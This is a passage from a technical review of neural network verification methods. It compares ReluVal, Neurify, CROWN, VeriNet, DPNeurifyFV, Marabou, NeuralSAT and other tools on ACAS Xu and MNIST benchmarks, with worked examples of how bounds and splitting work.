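ReluVal was 68 times as fast as Reluplex on φ3 and 440 times as fast on φ4. Even if Reluplex used only one of the four cores, ReluVal was still at least 17 and 110 times as fast after adjusting for the difference. ReluVal was also 47 and 314 times as fast as Marabou. Tran and colleagues were presenting a competing tool, so they had no reason to favor ReluVal.

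The approximate version of NNV is the fastest in the table, but it is incomplete. Of the 42 networks on which each property holds, it proved φ3 on 29 and φ4 on 32, and it returned "unknown" for all the rest. Tran and colleagues correctly report that its running time on φ3 is 8 times faster than ReluVal's, but ReluVal reached a verdict on all 45 networks.

(The text of the NNV paper defines "SAT" as safe, but its tables follow the usual convention and give "SAT" to the three networks that violate the property, N(1,7), N(1,8) and N(1,9).)

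ReluVal's advantage over Reluplex varied widely between networks, even within one property. On φ3, ReluVal took 0.06 seconds for N(5,8), about 5,200 times as fast as Reluplex. For N(3,6), ReluVal took 139 seconds, Reluplex 255 and Marabou 120. Three networks, N(1,1), N(3,6) and N(4,2), accounted for 78% of ReluVal's time on φ3. Networks that are hard for ReluVal, which bisects inputs, aren't necessarily hard for a method that splits neurons.

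Marabou has a parallel mode that divides each problem into parts. This mode took 111,880 seconds on φ3, nearly six times as long as ordinary Marabou. N(1,1) alone took 73,560 of those seconds.

#### Old and new times compared

Reluplex's times were similar in every test. Its total for φ3 was 28,156 seconds in 2017, 35,040 in the ReluVal paper and 28,454 in the NNV paper. For φ4, the totals were 12,475, 13,920 and 11,880. The 2020 test included three additional networks, but they barely affect the totals because Reluplex took only a few seconds on each. The machines had different numbers of cores, so the similar times are also consistent with Reluplex using only one.

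Tran and colleagues found ReluVal 46 times faster on φ3 and 16 times faster on φ4 than in its own paper, although their desktop had fewer cores. Wang and colleagues had reported 19,019 seconds on φ3 and 442 on φ4, while Tran and colleagues measured 416 and 27. The hardware can't explain this, because Reluplex gained less than a quarter. Tran and colleagues don't comment on the difference, but they probably used an improved version of ReluVal.

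The 2018 table understates how fast ReluVal could run on φ3 and φ4, which casts doubt on Neurify's 20-fold gain over ReluVal. Neurify's published times were 601 seconds for φ3 and 55 seconds for φ4, both slower than ReluVal's in 2020. Neurify may have improved as well, but Tran and colleagues didn't test it.

The 2020 experiments left out φ1 and φ2, partly because these properties take so long to run. The results therefore confirm ReluVal's advantage where the input boxes are small, but they don't show whether ReluVal also improved on φ2, on which it had barely beaten Reluplex.

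#### The survey by Liu and colleagues

Liu and colleagues also timed many verifiers side by side, but their results don't show which of the original tools is faster, because they tested their own Julia versions, which put readability before speed. Their Reluplex, for instance, splits a neuron as soon as it finds a pair of values that violates the ReLU constraint, whereas the original first tries several repairs.

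For ACAS Xu they tested one property, a simplified φ10 with three of the five inputs fixed. Their Reluplex proved it in 2,911 seconds, while their ReluVal returned "unknown" after 0.0225 seconds. The ratio of these times, about 129,000, is not a valid speed-up because their ReluVal neither proved nor disproved the property. The original ReluVal had proved the full φ10 in 11 seconds, so this failure is weak evidence against the method itself.

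The survey is more useful on the time it takes to compute bounds. Liu and colleagues timed the methods on two networks, each with ten hidden layers of 20 neurons. On a network with random weights and a single input, one pass of ReluVal's symbolic intervals took 0.2 milliseconds, while Planet's linear programs took 2.3 seconds. On an MNIST network with 784 inputs, ReluVal took 0.135 seconds and Planet took 30 seconds. Planet's bounds were the tightest on both networks, followed by Neurify's and then ReluVal's. Neurify took 24 milliseconds on the random network but 64 seconds on the MNIST network, longer than Planet. Liu and colleagues suspect that their own implementation is the reason.

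Bounds that are quick to compute helped much less on larger problems. Liu and colleagues also tried 150 properties of MNIST networks with 256 neurons per layer, with a limit of 2,500 seconds per property. Their versions of Planet, Reluplex and ReluVal did not finish any of them.

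## From 2019: tighter symbolic bounds and better splitting

According to its paper, Neurify keeps a lower and an upper bound formula for each neuron, and later layers may use the lower one in one place and the upper one in another. The resulting bound is then computed as if the neuron had two different values at once. This error builds up from layer to layer, and the search needs more splits to compensate. From 2019 on, several groups found ways to avoid much of this error and better rules for choosing what to split.

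### Substituting backwards: CROWN and DeepPoly

Huan Zhang and colleagues published CROWN in 2018, and Gagandeep Singh and colleagues published DeepPoly in 2019. Bak, Liu and Johnson (2021) describe the two as mathematically equivalent in *The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)*. Both substitute backwards from the output, as Fast-Lin does, but they choose the slope of the lower line separately for each neuron.

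A network with a single unstable neuron shows what each of these choices does. The input x ranges from −2 to 1, and the first neuron outputs h = max(0, x). Two neurons in the next layer compute 2h + 2 and h + 2. Both values are always positive, so the ReLUs leave them unchanged. The output is (2h + 2) − (h + 2) = h, which lies between 0 and 1.

Neurify's parallel lines for h are x/3 and (x + 2)/3. Forward propagation builds the output's upper bound from the upper formula of 2h + 2 and the lower formula of h + 2:

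$$\left(\frac{2(x+2)}{3} + 2\right) - \left(\frac{x}{3} + 2\right) = \frac{x+4}{3} \le \frac{5}{3}.$$

This uses the upper line for h in one neuron and the lower line in the other. Backward substitution first writes the output in terms of h, so the output simplifies to h, and then replaces h with a line. This lowers the upper bound to 1.

The lower line can have any slope from 0 to 1, as long as it passes through the origin. The area between it and the upper line changes linearly with the slope, so it is smallest when the slope is either 0 or 1. For a neuron whose input ranges from l to u, CROWN and DeepPoly use slope 1 if u is at least |l|, and slope 0 otherwise. In the example, u is 1 and |l| is 2, so the lower line is 0. The area between the lines is then 1.5, compared with 2 for the parallel lines.

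| Output range (true range [0, 1]) | Parallel lines | Adaptive lower line |
|---|---|---|
| Forward propagation | [−1.33, 1.67] | [−1, 2] |
| Backward substitution | [−0.67, 1] | [0, 1] |

The adaptive line alone does not tighten the range here, because forward propagation gives a range of width 3 with either line. Combined with backward substitution, the adaptive line gives the exact range.

Backward substitution takes longer because the verifier needs a neuron's range before it can draw the neuron's lines, and finding that range requires a separate substitution all the way back to the inputs. *Optimized Symbolic Interval Propagation for Neural Network Verification* (Kern, Kleine Büning and Sinz, 2022) points out that the number of passes grows quadratically with the number of layers. An ACAS Xu network requires about 2.8 million multiplications per box, about 18 times as many as ReluVal's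 forward pass. Backward substitution also can't use Neurify's separate ranges for a neuron's lower and upper formulas.

### VeriNet: one formula and a list of errors

VeriNet gets the same cancellation from a single forward pass. Henriksen and Lomuscio (2020), in *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Adaptive Refinement and Adversarial Search*, describe a scheme that stores one formula q(x) per neuron instead of two. The formula gives the value the neuron's input would have if every earlier unstable neuron sat on its lower line. Next to it, VeriNet stores a list of errors, one for each earlier neuron. The error eᵢ is the most that the value can change if neuron i sits on its upper line instead. The neuron's input z then satisfies

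$$\min_x q(x) + \sum_{e_i<0} e_i \;\le\; z \;\le\; \max_x q(x) + \sum_{e_i>0} e_i .$$

In the example, h has the formula x/3 and an error of 2/3. The next layer turns these into 2x/3 + 2 with an error of 4/3, and x/3 + 2 with an error of 2/3. Subtracting both the formulas and the errors leaves x/3 with an error of 2/3, so the output lies in [−0.67, 1]. Backward substitution with parallel lines gave the same result. The scheme requires parallel lines, because only then is the gap between them the same for every input.

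Henriksen and Lomuscio note that the latest version of Neurify's code already used this scheme, although the Neurify paper describes the older one with two formulas. Timings of "Neurify" from different years may therefore refer to different methods.

VeriNet also improves the search for counterexamples. Like Neurify, it first tests a point from a linear programming solver. If the network behaves correctly at that point, VeriNet follows the gradient towards a violation. On networks that classify MNIST digits, it found every violation in under a second, while comparable tools timed out after an hour on several of them. Overall, VeriNet was about ten times faster than other complete tools on properties that hold and about a thousand times faster on violated ones.

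#### Counting a split's indirect effects

The first VeriNet handled only robustness properties, in which one class must always score highest, so it could not express that COC must not have the lowest score. *DEEPSPLIT* (Henriksen and Lomuscio, 2021) removed this restriction and changed the rule for choosing splits.

Splitting a neuron removes its error from the output bound, which is the *direct* effect. It also narrows the ranges of later neurons, so the lines around those neurons fit more closely and their errors shrink as well. Earlier rules ignored this *indirect* effect. DeepSplit gives neuron n the score

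$$s(n) = d(n) + \sum_m \frac{e_{n,m}}{b_m}\, s(m),$$

where d(n) is the direct effect, m runs over the neurons in later hidden layers, and e_{n,m} is the error that n contributes to m. The number b_m is m's upper bound if that error is positive, and its lower bound if it is negative. Suppose m's input can reach 4 and n contributes an error of 2. Removing that error would bring m about halfway to being inactive, so n is credited with half of m's score. Neurons in the last hidden layer have only a direct effect, so DeepSplit starts there and works backwards.

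DeepSplit can score inputs in the same way and bisect them, but only down to a set depth, since unlimited bisection would make the method incomplete. It also runs backward substitution before the forward pass and keeps the tighter range for each neuron. Finally, it gives the solver each neuron's error as a single variable shared by all constraints, so the error must have the same value in every constraint.

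Henriksen and Lomuscio switched these parts off one at a time on an MNIST network with two layers of 256 neurons:

| Version | Cases solved | Time compared with full version | Branches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full version | 75 | 1 | 8,643 |
| Without shared error variables | 75 | 5.9 | 82,966 |
| Direct effect only | 75 | 13.6 | 174,040 |
| Without backward substitution | 72 | 176 | 1,470,569 |

Backward substitution mattered far more than the splitting rule the tool is named after, and it barely changed the time per branch.

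On fully connected MNIST networks, DeepSplit was 90 times faster than the original VeriNet and 157 times faster than nnenum, a set-based verifier. On convolutional networks, it was 12 and 7 times faster, respectively. Henriksen and Lomuscio calculated each ratio by comparing the total time each tool took on its n fastest cases, where n is the number solved by the less successful of the two, so the totals may cover different problems.

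#### VeriNet on ACAS Xu

DeepSplit's own tests did not include ACAS Xu, but Henriksen and Lomuscio added the method to VeriNet before the 2021 competition. Bak and colleagues report that VeriNet solved 185 of the 186 ACAS Xu instances, each within 116 seconds, finding that the property holds in 138 and is violated in 47. It was fastest or tied for fastest on 117 instances. The competition counted any time below one second as one second, so most of these probably took about a second or less.

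Harder instances still took a while. VeriNet needed 41.1 seconds to prove φ2 on N(4,2), while nnenum needed 6.4.

Debona, a modified copy of VeriNet, solved only 126 of the 186 instances. It replaces VeriNet's parallel lines with independent lower and upper bounds, which fit the ReLU more closely. Debona was probably copied from VeriNet before the merger with DeepSplit. If so, the closer bounds did not make up for the older splitting rule, though the tools may have differed in other ways too.

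### DPNeurifyFV: new variables for chosen neurons

Kern and colleagues designed DPNeurifyFV for networks with few inputs. It bisects inputs, as ReluVal does. It propagates two formulas forward, as the Neurify paper describes, but also uses the adaptive lower line. Their main improvement prevents a neuron's two formulas from mixing. At a chosen unstable neuron, DPNeurifyFV stores both formulas and passes on a *fresh variable* v as both the neuron's lower and upper bound. Later layers treat v like an additional input.

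In the example with h = max(0, x), the next layer computes 2v + 2 and v + 2, and the output is v. DPNeurifyFV then replaces v with 0 for the lower bound and with (x + 2)/3 for the upper bound, which gives the exact range, [0, 1], in one forward pass.

Giving every unstable neuron a variable would not work. Each variable adds a coefficient to every later formula, which slows propagation. New variables can also prevent older ones from cancelling. If two neurons both depend on v and each gets its own variable, the formulas they pass on no longer contain v, so it can't cancel between them. The stored formulas don't record this shared dependence on v either, because they refer only to the network's inputs.

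In 2020, Brandon Paulsen and colleagues introduced fresh variables in NeuroDiff, a tool for comparing two networks, and assigned them to the earliest unstable neurons. Kern and colleagues tried this on N(1,1) with the input box of φ1. The first few variables tightened the output bound, but too many made it much looser. They therefore limited variables to a fixed fraction of the neurons in each layer, giving priority to unstable neurons with the widest numerical ranges. They assigned none to the last hidden layer, since nothing can cancel after it. In their tests, they allowed up to 20 variables in total and assigned them to at most half of the neurons in any layer, not counting inactive ones.

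#### Which input to bisect

Under ReluVal's rule (gradient times range), an input can score highly without causing any relaxation error. An example is the network 5·max(0, x₁ + 1) + max(0, x₂), with both inputs between −1 and 1, and the property that the output never falls below −0.5. The first neuron is always active, so only the second causes error. With the adaptive line, the output's lower bound is −1.

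Bisecting x₂ makes the second neuron stable in both halves and proves the property immediately. ReluVal's rule scores x₁ at 10 and x₂ at 2, so it would bisect x₁ three times before bisecting x₂.

DPNeurifyFV instead adds up how strongly each input affects the ranges of the unstable neurons:

$$s(x_i) = \frac{w_i}{2} \sum_j \left(|a_{ij}| + |b_{ij}|\right).$$

Here wᵢ is the width of the i-th input's range, and a_{ij} and b_{ij} are that input's coefficients in the lower and upper formulas of the j-th unstable neuron. In the example, x₁ scores 0 and x₂ scores 2. *Fast Neural Network Verification via Shadow Prices* (2019) had already compared gradient-based splits on ACAS Xu with splits based on estimated bounds. According to Henriksen and Lomuscio, that method solves a linear program covering all the network's ReLUs, whereas the new score needs only coefficients that the forward pass has already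 computed.

DPNeurifyFV also makes two smaller changes. Bisecting a box can change the slope of an adaptive lower line, which sometimes makes later bounds looser even though the box is smaller. The method therefore keeps the larger box's bound whenever that bound is tighter. It also looks for counterexamples at the corner of the box where the output's symbolic upper bound is largest, instead of at the midpoint. The numerical bound already comes from this corner, so finding it takes no extra work.

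#### Results on 180 instances

Kern and colleagues ran φ1 to φ4 on all 45 networks, with a single thread on a desktop computer and 60 seconds per instance. They compared DPNeurifyFV with nnenum and with ZoPE, a tool that computes bounds with zonotopes and bisects the widest input. They also tested versions of their own tool with one part removed or replaced. Their times cover only solved instances, so the last column adds 60 seconds for each undecided one:

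| Tool or version | Violated | Holds | Undecided | Time on solved (s) | Time including undecided (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nnenum | 44 | 131 | 5 | 1,048 | 1,348 |
| ZoPE | 44 | 132 | 4 | 206 | 446 |
| DPNeurifyFV | 45 | 133 | 2 | 53 | 173 |
| no fresh variables | 45 | 124 | 11 | 1,391 | 2,051 |
| no new splitting rule | 45 | 132 | 3 | 346 | 526 |
| NeuroDiff's choice of neurons | 45 | 133 | 2 | 76 | 196 |
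| midpoints as candidates | 45 | 133 | 2 | 66 | 186 |

Kern and colleagues report speed-ups of 19 times over nnenum and 4 times over ZoPE. These fall to 8 and 2.6 times when the undecided instances are included. Because nnenum can divide its work between processes, the gap with nnenum would be smaller on a machine with many cores.

Fresh variables made the largest difference. Without them, DPNeurifyFV took 26 times as long on the instances it solved and solved nine fewer. This version still had the adaptive line and the new splitting rule, so neither can make up for formulas that don't cancel. Removing the splitting rule made the tool 6.6 times slower. Testing midpoints instead of corners doubled the time on violated properties and barely changed it on the others.

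Neurify's times for the same four properties, published in 2018, total 17,606 seconds over 163 instances, using many threads. DPNeurifyFV solved 178 instances in 53 seconds with one thread. The machines differ and the two undecided instances may be among the hardest, but a more than 300-fold difference in time leaves little doubt that the methods themselves improved.

### Zonotopes and star sets

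Other verifiers describe the possible values of a whole layer as one geometric set. A *zonotope* consists of a centre plus a sum of fixed vectors, each multiplied by a number that can vary independently between −1 and 1. To pass a zonotope through a linear layer, the verifier only has to transform the centre and the vectors. An unstable ReLU adds one vector, which covers the gap between two parallel lines. VeriNet's formula and error list describe the same kind of set in different notation, with the inputs and the errors as the varying numbers. The verifier finds a neuron's range by adding up absolute values, so zonotopes are very fast, but they can't represent the adaptive line or the tighter triangle that Planet uses.

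A *star set* has the same form, except that the varying numbers must satisfy a list of linear constraints. It can therefore include all three sides of the triangle around each ReLU, but finding a neuron's range requires solving linear programs. A verifier can also avoid approximation by cutting the star in two at every unstable neuron. nnenum combines several kinds of zonotopes, star sets and parallel splitting of neurons. It also solved 185 ACAS Xu instances in the 2021 competition, and was faster than VeriNet overall.

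Tran, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues (2019), in *Star-Based Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks*, compared the approximations without any splitting. They used eleven networks on which φ3 holds, and programmed the zonotope and DeepPoly methods themselves:

| Method | φ3 proved, of 11 | Time per network |
|---|---|---|
| Zonotopes | 4 | 0.05 to 0.1 s |
| DeepPoly | 5 | 5.3 to 6.4 s |
| Star sets | 11 | 5.5 to 7.5 s |

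The star sets' perfect score is probably due partly to the choice of networks, since the approximate method proved φ3 on only 29 of 42 networks in the later NNV tests. The DeepPoly times also don't reliably indicate the original tool's speed. Tran and colleagues treat each neuron's range as a linear optimization problem, although the extremes of a linear formula over a box can be computed directly from the signs of its coefficients.

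(The paper also has five rows for φ2, which are hard to trust. They list the property as holding on four networks with a previous advisory other than COC, while Katz and colleagues found it violated on all but one of the 36 such networks. Tran and colleagues may have tested a different condition.)

The exact star method was on average 19 times faster than Reluplex, but it used 90 cores. On φ3 for N(2,8), it took 790 seconds with one core and 80 seconds with ten, while Reluplex took 653 seconds. It also computes the full set of outputs, which for this network consists of only 421 stars. Tran and colleagues used this set to check a stricter property that the network violates. They found that 60 of the stars violate it, and in about one second they traced these back to every input that causes a violation. ReluVal and Neurify normally stop at one counterexample.

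### How tight can a single pass be?

All of these tools combine fairly quick bounds with many splits. Khalife, Farhood and Garoche (2026), in *Quadratic Characterizations for Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks*, put far more work into each bound instead. They describe a ReLU with output h and input z by three inequalities:

$$h \ge 0, \qquad h \ge z, \qquad h\,(z-h) \ge 0 .$$

The first two make the product in the third zero or negative, so it must be exactly zero, and h must equal either 0 or z. The inequalities therefore describe a single neuron exactly. To bound the whole network, Khalife and colleagues combine the inequalities of all neurons in a semidefinite program, an optimization problem over matrices, which introduces some error. A second version adds constraints that link neurons in groups of up to ten. A third version also computes tighter ranges for each layer's neurons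 before bounding the output.

They measured the output ranges on the input box of φ1, averaged over the ACAS Xu networks and without splitting. The table shows the range of the COC score. The comparison includes CORA, which uses zonotopes, and α-CROWN, a version of CROWN that adjusts its bounds by gradient steps. The semidefinite times are ten times the reported time per bound, since five outputs have ten bounds:

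| Method | Average width | Time per network |
|---|---|---|
| CORA | 5,241.5 | 0.16 s |
| α-CROWN | 373.3 | 3.1 s |
| NNV (star sets) | 332.0 | 5.9 s |
| Semidefinite, separate neurons | 182.2 | 83 s |
| Semidefinite, linked neurons | 128.2 | 40 min |
| Semidefinite, linked neurons and tighter ranges | 93.1 | 43 min, plus the ranges |

The tightest version gives a range a quarter as wide as α-CROWN's, but takes more than 800 times as long. Even this range is probably far too wide to prove φ1. The property's limit of 1,500 corresponds to about 4 in the benchmark networks' scaled scores, and the widths are most likely in the same units. Khalife and colleagues report that they verified φ1, φ3 and φ4 on all networks these apply to, but their procedure splits the input box whenever one pass is inconclusive. They don't state how long this took. DPNeurifyFV averaged 0.3 seconds per solved instance,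 including all splits.

Bounds that are slow to compute may be more useful as preparation for a fast search. Khalife and colleagues point out that a verifier could compute the neurons' ranges once for the whole box and reuse them on every piece, since a range that is valid on a box is also valid on any piece of it. When they gave their ranges to α-CROWN, its output ranges became about 33% narrower. The benefit would shrink as the search split the box further, because on a small enough piece even a quick method finds tighter ranges than those computed for the whole box.

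## From 2019: solver-based tools take up symbolic bounds

Symbolic intervals can be combined with SMT solving, although the 2018 papers presented them as alternatives. Reluplex also relies on bounds, which symbolic propagation can supply. Several groups built such combinations from 2019 onwards. Their results help show how much of ReluVal's speed came from better bounds and how much from not using a solver.

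### Better starting bounds for Reluplex

In *Analyzing Deep Neural Networks with Symbolic Propagation*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2019) gave Reluplex tighter starting bounds without changing its search. Their method carries formulas forward as ReluVal does, except at unstable neurons, where it introduces a fresh variable for the neuron's output, ranging from 0 to the neuron's largest possible value. DPNeurifyFV later also introduced fresh variables, at chosen neurons.

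For example, let x lie between 4 and 6 and y between 4.5 and 5, and let a network compute max(0, 2x + 3y) − max(0, x − y). The first neuron is always active. The second receives a value between −1 and 1.5, so a variable s between 0 and 1.5 stands for its output. The network's output is then 2x + 3y − s, which lies between 20 and 27.

Tighter bounds identify more stable neurons before the search begins. If a neuron is certainly active, for example, Reluplex can replace h = max(0, z) with h = z, which never needs a split. On a digit-recognition network with 600 ReLUs and a medium-sized permitted change, plain intervals identified 160 neurons as stable, symbolic propagation identified 510, and Planet, which solves linear programs, identified 558.

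Yang and colleagues then returned to N(1,1) and the five points at which Katz and colleagues had tested whether small input changes alter the advisory. They ran Reluplex with five sizes of change at each point, from 0.01 to 0.1. These are the total times in seconds:

| Point | Reluplex alone | With symbolic bounds | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 879 | 368 | 2.4 |
| 2 | 8,451 | 412 | 21 |
| 3 | 1,615 | 115 | 14 |
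| 4 | 1,831 | 483 | 3.8 |
| 5 | 20,216 | 3,698 | 5.5 |
| **Total** | **32,992** | **5,076** | **6.5** |

Computing the bounds took less than a second per query. The longest proof, at point 5, fell from four hours to 33 minutes, and one at point 2 fell from 6,513 seconds to 141. Two queries that ended in a violation took slightly longer with the bounds.

The two versions disagree on one query at point 4. Reluplex without the bounds found a violation, but Reluplex with the bounds reported that the property holds, so at least one verdict is wrong. Yang and colleagues do not discuss this query, although they warn that Reluplex's floating-point arithmetic can produce wrong answers. Excluding the query raises the overall ratio only to 6.9.

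### Marabou: bounds during the search

The experiment with Reluplex used symbolic bounds only once, at the start. Marabou, which Reluplex's developers and others released in 2019, recomputes them during the search. Whenever the search narrows a variable's range, Marabou can propagate the new range through the network and pass any tighter bounds back to the solver. It also has its own simplex program, because exchanging data with an external one had slowed Reluplex.

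These changes alone did not close the gap. In the NNV tests, ordinary Marabou was only about 1.4 times as fast as Reluplex on φ3 and φ4. In Marabou's own first tests, on 180 ACAS Xu instances, Marabou was generally slower than ReluVal with four cores but faster on average with 64.

Marabou can use so many cores because it divides the input box into parts, as Wu, Ozdemir and colleagues (2020) describe in *Parallelization Techniques for Verifying Neural Networks*. For an ACAS Xu network and eight cores, it starts with eight parts and gives each 30 seconds. If a part runs out of time, Marabou cuts it into four and gives each piece 45 seconds, and so on. The work on an unfinished part is lost, but fewer than a quarter of the solver runs in a completed proof can time out, because each timeout creates four new runs.

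For networks with at most ten inputs, Marabou also began splitting a neuron after one repair instead of 20. On ACAS Xu, it therefore largely stopped postponing splits, which had been Reluplex's original idea.

Wu and colleagues compared several versions with Neurify on φ1 to φ4 for all 45 networks, with a limit of one hour per instance. The times are in seconds and cover only the solved instances:

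| Tool | Cores | Holds | Time | Violated | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marabou, undivided | 1 | 101 | 57,398 | 40 | 17,224 |
| Marabou, dividing by neuron states | 8 | 125 | 45,036 | 45 | 5,009 |
| Marabou, dividing the input box | 8 | 130 | 48,954 | 45 | 4,884 |
| Neurify | 8 | 133 | 1,438 | 39 | 4,167 |

Neurify took 11 seconds per proof on average, while Marabou took 377 when it divided the input box, about 35 times as long. On violated properties, both took about 108 seconds per solved instance, and Neurify missed six violations that Marabou found. According to Wu and colleagues, Neurify searches for violations by sampling random points, so finding one depends on luck. If every unsolved instance counts as a full hour, Neurify is only 2.1 times as fast as this version of Marabou.

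Marabou can also use its solver to determine the states of neurons in advance. It assumes that an unstable neuron is in one state and searches for a contradiction for up to two seconds. If it finds one, the neuron must be in the other state. On ACAS Xu, this solved no additional instances and increased the total time. Symbolic propagation, by comparison, took less than a second for a whole network.

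Wu and colleagues also ran the same procedure on five of the hardest provable ACAS Xu instances, using a cloud service with up to 1,000 workers. The running time fell steadily as workers were added, up to more than a hundred, and levelled off only when a run took just a few minutes.

### Marabou 2.0 replaces the Reluplex procedure

By 2024, Marabou's default settings kept little of Reluplex's original search. Wu, Isac and colleagues (2024) report in *Marabou 2.0* that the tool now computes DeepPoly or CROWN bounds each time the search reaches a new state. These are the backward-substitution bounds that had overtaken Neurify's.

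The new version also makes splitting faster. Before the search, it adds a variable a = h − z for each ReLU, with the constraint a ≥ 0. Marabou can then make the neuron active with just the bound a ≤ 0, or inactive with just h ≤ 0. It no longer has to add equations and rebuild the simplex tableau, and this change cut the simplex program's running time by more than half.

The DeepSoI method replaces Reluplex's one-by-one repairs. It adds up how far all pairs of variables are from satisfying their ReLU constraints and tries to reduce this sum to zero. *Efficient Neural Network Analysis with Sum-of-Infeasibilities* (2022) compares the two procedures on 990 problems with image and aircraft-taxiing networks. DeepSoI solved 730 and the Reluplex procedure solved 263, in similar total times.

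Wu, Isac and colleagues compared Marabou 2.0 with an early version that already had symbolic bounds. With one core, the new version was at least twice as fast on 428 of 745 instances and at least ten times as fast on 263. One group of instances uses ACAS Xu networks, but it involves patterns of active neurons rather than the standard properties φ1 to φ10, so the comparison doesn't show how much faster Marabou 2.0 is on those properties.

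### NeuralSAT: learning from contradictions

Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer (2023), in *A DPLL(T) Framework for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, combined symbolic bounds with conflict-driven clause learning, a technique behind much of the success of modern SAT solvers. When such a solver reaches a contradiction, it identifies the earlier choices that caused it and stores a clause, a rule that forbids repeating them. Reluplex already used conflict analysis to jump back over irrelevant splits, and the paper's tool, NeuralSAT, also stores the learned clauses.

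NeuralSAT assigns each neuron a true-or-false variable for whether it is active. A SAT-style search chooses the values, while bound propagation and linear programming check whether a counterexample is still possible.

A small example has inputs x₁ between −1 and 1 and x₂ between −2 and 2. Neuron A receives 1 − x₁/2 + x₂/2 and neuron B receives x₁ + x₂ − 1. The output is B's value minus A's value minus 1, and the property is that it never exceeds 0. The first bound on the output is 1, so NeuralSAT has to search:

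1. **Decide.** It assumes that B is inactive.
2. **Detect a conflict.** B's value is now 0, so the output is at most −1 and no counterexample exists in this case.
3. **Learn.** The assumption about B was the only one, so NeuralSAT stores the clause "B is active" and withdraws the assumption.
4. **Propagate.** The clause forces B to be active, so x₁ + x₂ > 1. Since x₁ is at most 1, x₂ must be positive, which makes A's input at least 0.5. A is therefore active too.

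With both neurons active, the output is 1.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ − 3, which is at most −0.5. This is another contradiction, and NeuralSAT has no assumptions left to withdraw, so the property holds.

Ordinary branch and bound would do much the same here, because the learned clause only sends the search to the other branch. Clauses become more useful when a contradiction involves only some of the choices. Suppose NeuralSAT already knows four rules about neurons 1 to 5:

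- If 1 is active, 2 is active.
- If 1 is active and 5 is inactive, 3 is active.
- If 2 is active, 4 is active.
- 3 and 4 cannot both be active.

NeuralSAT's third decision made neuron 5 inactive, and its sixth now makes neuron 1 active. The rules then force neurons 2, 3 and 4 to be active, which contradicts the last rule. The fourth and fifth decisions did not contribute to the contradiction. NeuralSAT learns the clause "1 is inactive or 5 is active", returns to the third decision and immediately sets neuron 1 to inactive. It can apply the same clause elsewhere in the search, even after a restart.

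Shorter clauses are more valuable because a clause about c neurons excludes one in 2ᶜ activation patterns. On the largest network in their tests, with 62,464 neurons, Duong and colleagues found an average length of 16, and a clause of that length excludes about one pattern in 65,000. *PICID* (2025) describes an extension of Marabou designed to produce shorter clauses. The extension examines Marabou's proof of each contradiction and keeps only the decisions that the proof needs.

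Duong and colleagues tested restarts on 60 difficult image problems. NeuralSAT solved 58 with restarts and 38 without. Both versions used clause learning, so the result shows that restarts help a verifier with clause learning, but it doesn't measure the benefit of clause learning.

They also ran the 186 ACAS Xu instances on their own computer, with 64 cores, a graphics card and a limit of 15 minutes per instance. For comparison they included nnenum and α,β-CROWN, which combines CROWN-style bounds with branch and bound:

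| Tool | Holds | Violated | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| nnenum | 139 | 47 | 186 |
| α,β-CROWN | 139 | 46 | 185 |
| NeuralSAT | 137 | 47 | 184 |
| Marabou, 2021 version | 138 | 46 | 184 |
| Marabou, 2022 version | 97 | 45 | 142 |

These counts are weak evidence about clause learning, because NeuralSAT divides the input box on small networks such as these. Duong and colleagues expect clause learning to help mainly on larger networks, where a search has more time to collect clauses. They also credit input division for Marabou's good results. They don't explain why the 2022 version solved 42 fewer instances than its predecessor, but the drop shows how much a tool's version or settings can affect its results. Ladner and colleagues report that NeuralSAT came fourth overall in the 2026 competition.

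### Reusing contradictions after compression

A solver's record of contradictions can also help when the network changes. Developers compress networks to fit small devices by rounding the weights (*quantization*) or removing connections or neurons (*pruning*). The compressed network then needs a new proof.

Li and Li (2025), in *MUC-G4*, reuse the reasons behind the old proof. When their solver finds that a combination of neuron states is impossible, it removes every state that the contradiction doesn't need, leaving a *minimal unsatisfiable core*. In their example, the solver first finds a contradiction with three neurons inactive, but one of those inactive states is enough to cause it.

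For the compressed network, MUC-G4 checks whether each old core is still contradictory. If so, the tool can skip every branch that contains the core. Otherwise, it searches that part again. If the original network violated the property, MUC-G4 starts from the branch with the old counterexample.

Li and Li quantized all 45 ACAS Xu networks and checked φ1 and φ2. At least 90% of the cores in each proof remained valid, and all of them did in 17.4% of the cases. The cores made the solver 14.1 times as fast on average and let it settle about a third of the cases it had previously left undecided. The cases without a gain were mostly violations, which makes sense because cores show where no counterexample can be, and a search may find one quickly without that help.

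Pruning changed the proofs more. On digit-recognition networks with a fifth of their connections removed, less than a fifth of the cores survived in 16.7% of cases. The average speed-up was 9.2 times, but three cases became much slower.

Both tests used Li and Li's own solver as the baseline. It uses ordinary linear programming, and they acknowledge that its overall performance may be unsatisfactory. DPNeurifyFV needed only 0.3 seconds per solved instance on the original ACAS Xu networks, so a fast verifier could probably check the quantized networks from scratch sooner than MUC-G4 could by reusing its old proofs. Reuse is more promising for networks on which a single proof takes hours.

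### Better bounds or no solver?

Better bounds probably account for most of the 2018 advantage. The solver-based method of Bunel and colleagues matched Reluplex's results in about a hundredth of the time by recomputing bounds on every part of the box and choosing its splits well. ReluVal's median speedup over Reluplex was similar, at 107 times. Giving Reluplex symbolic bounds made it only 6.5 times faster, but it received those bounds just once.

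Avoiding the solver made each subproblem much faster to solve. The best estimate of this effect comes from the 2020 comparison of Marabou and Neurify. Both tools used symbolic bounds, divided the input box and ran on eight cores. Wu and colleagues note that Neurify calls a solver on other networks but not on ACAS Xu. Neurify's proofs were about 35 times as fast as Marabou's. Some of that speedup must come from Neurify's linear relaxation, which is tighter than the ReluVal-style bounds that Marabou used at the time, so the solver itself probably slowed Marabou by less than a factor of 35.

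The two effects also depend on each other, since ReluVal without its symbolic bounds took about 10,000 times as long.

Avoiding a solver helps mainly on networks with few inputs. In the same 2020 tests, Wu and colleagues ran 300 queries on digit-recognition networks with 784 inputs, where Neurify does use a solver. Neurify proved 153 of them. The best version of Marabou, which split neurons, proved 185, but Marabou proved only 78 when it divided the input box instead.

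## The yearly competition and ACAS Xu times up to 2026

Most of the speed-ups cited so far come from developers who timed their own tools against others on machines they chose. The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) offers a more neutral comparison. It has run every year since 2020 and includes ACAS Xu as a benchmark.

### Rules and scoring

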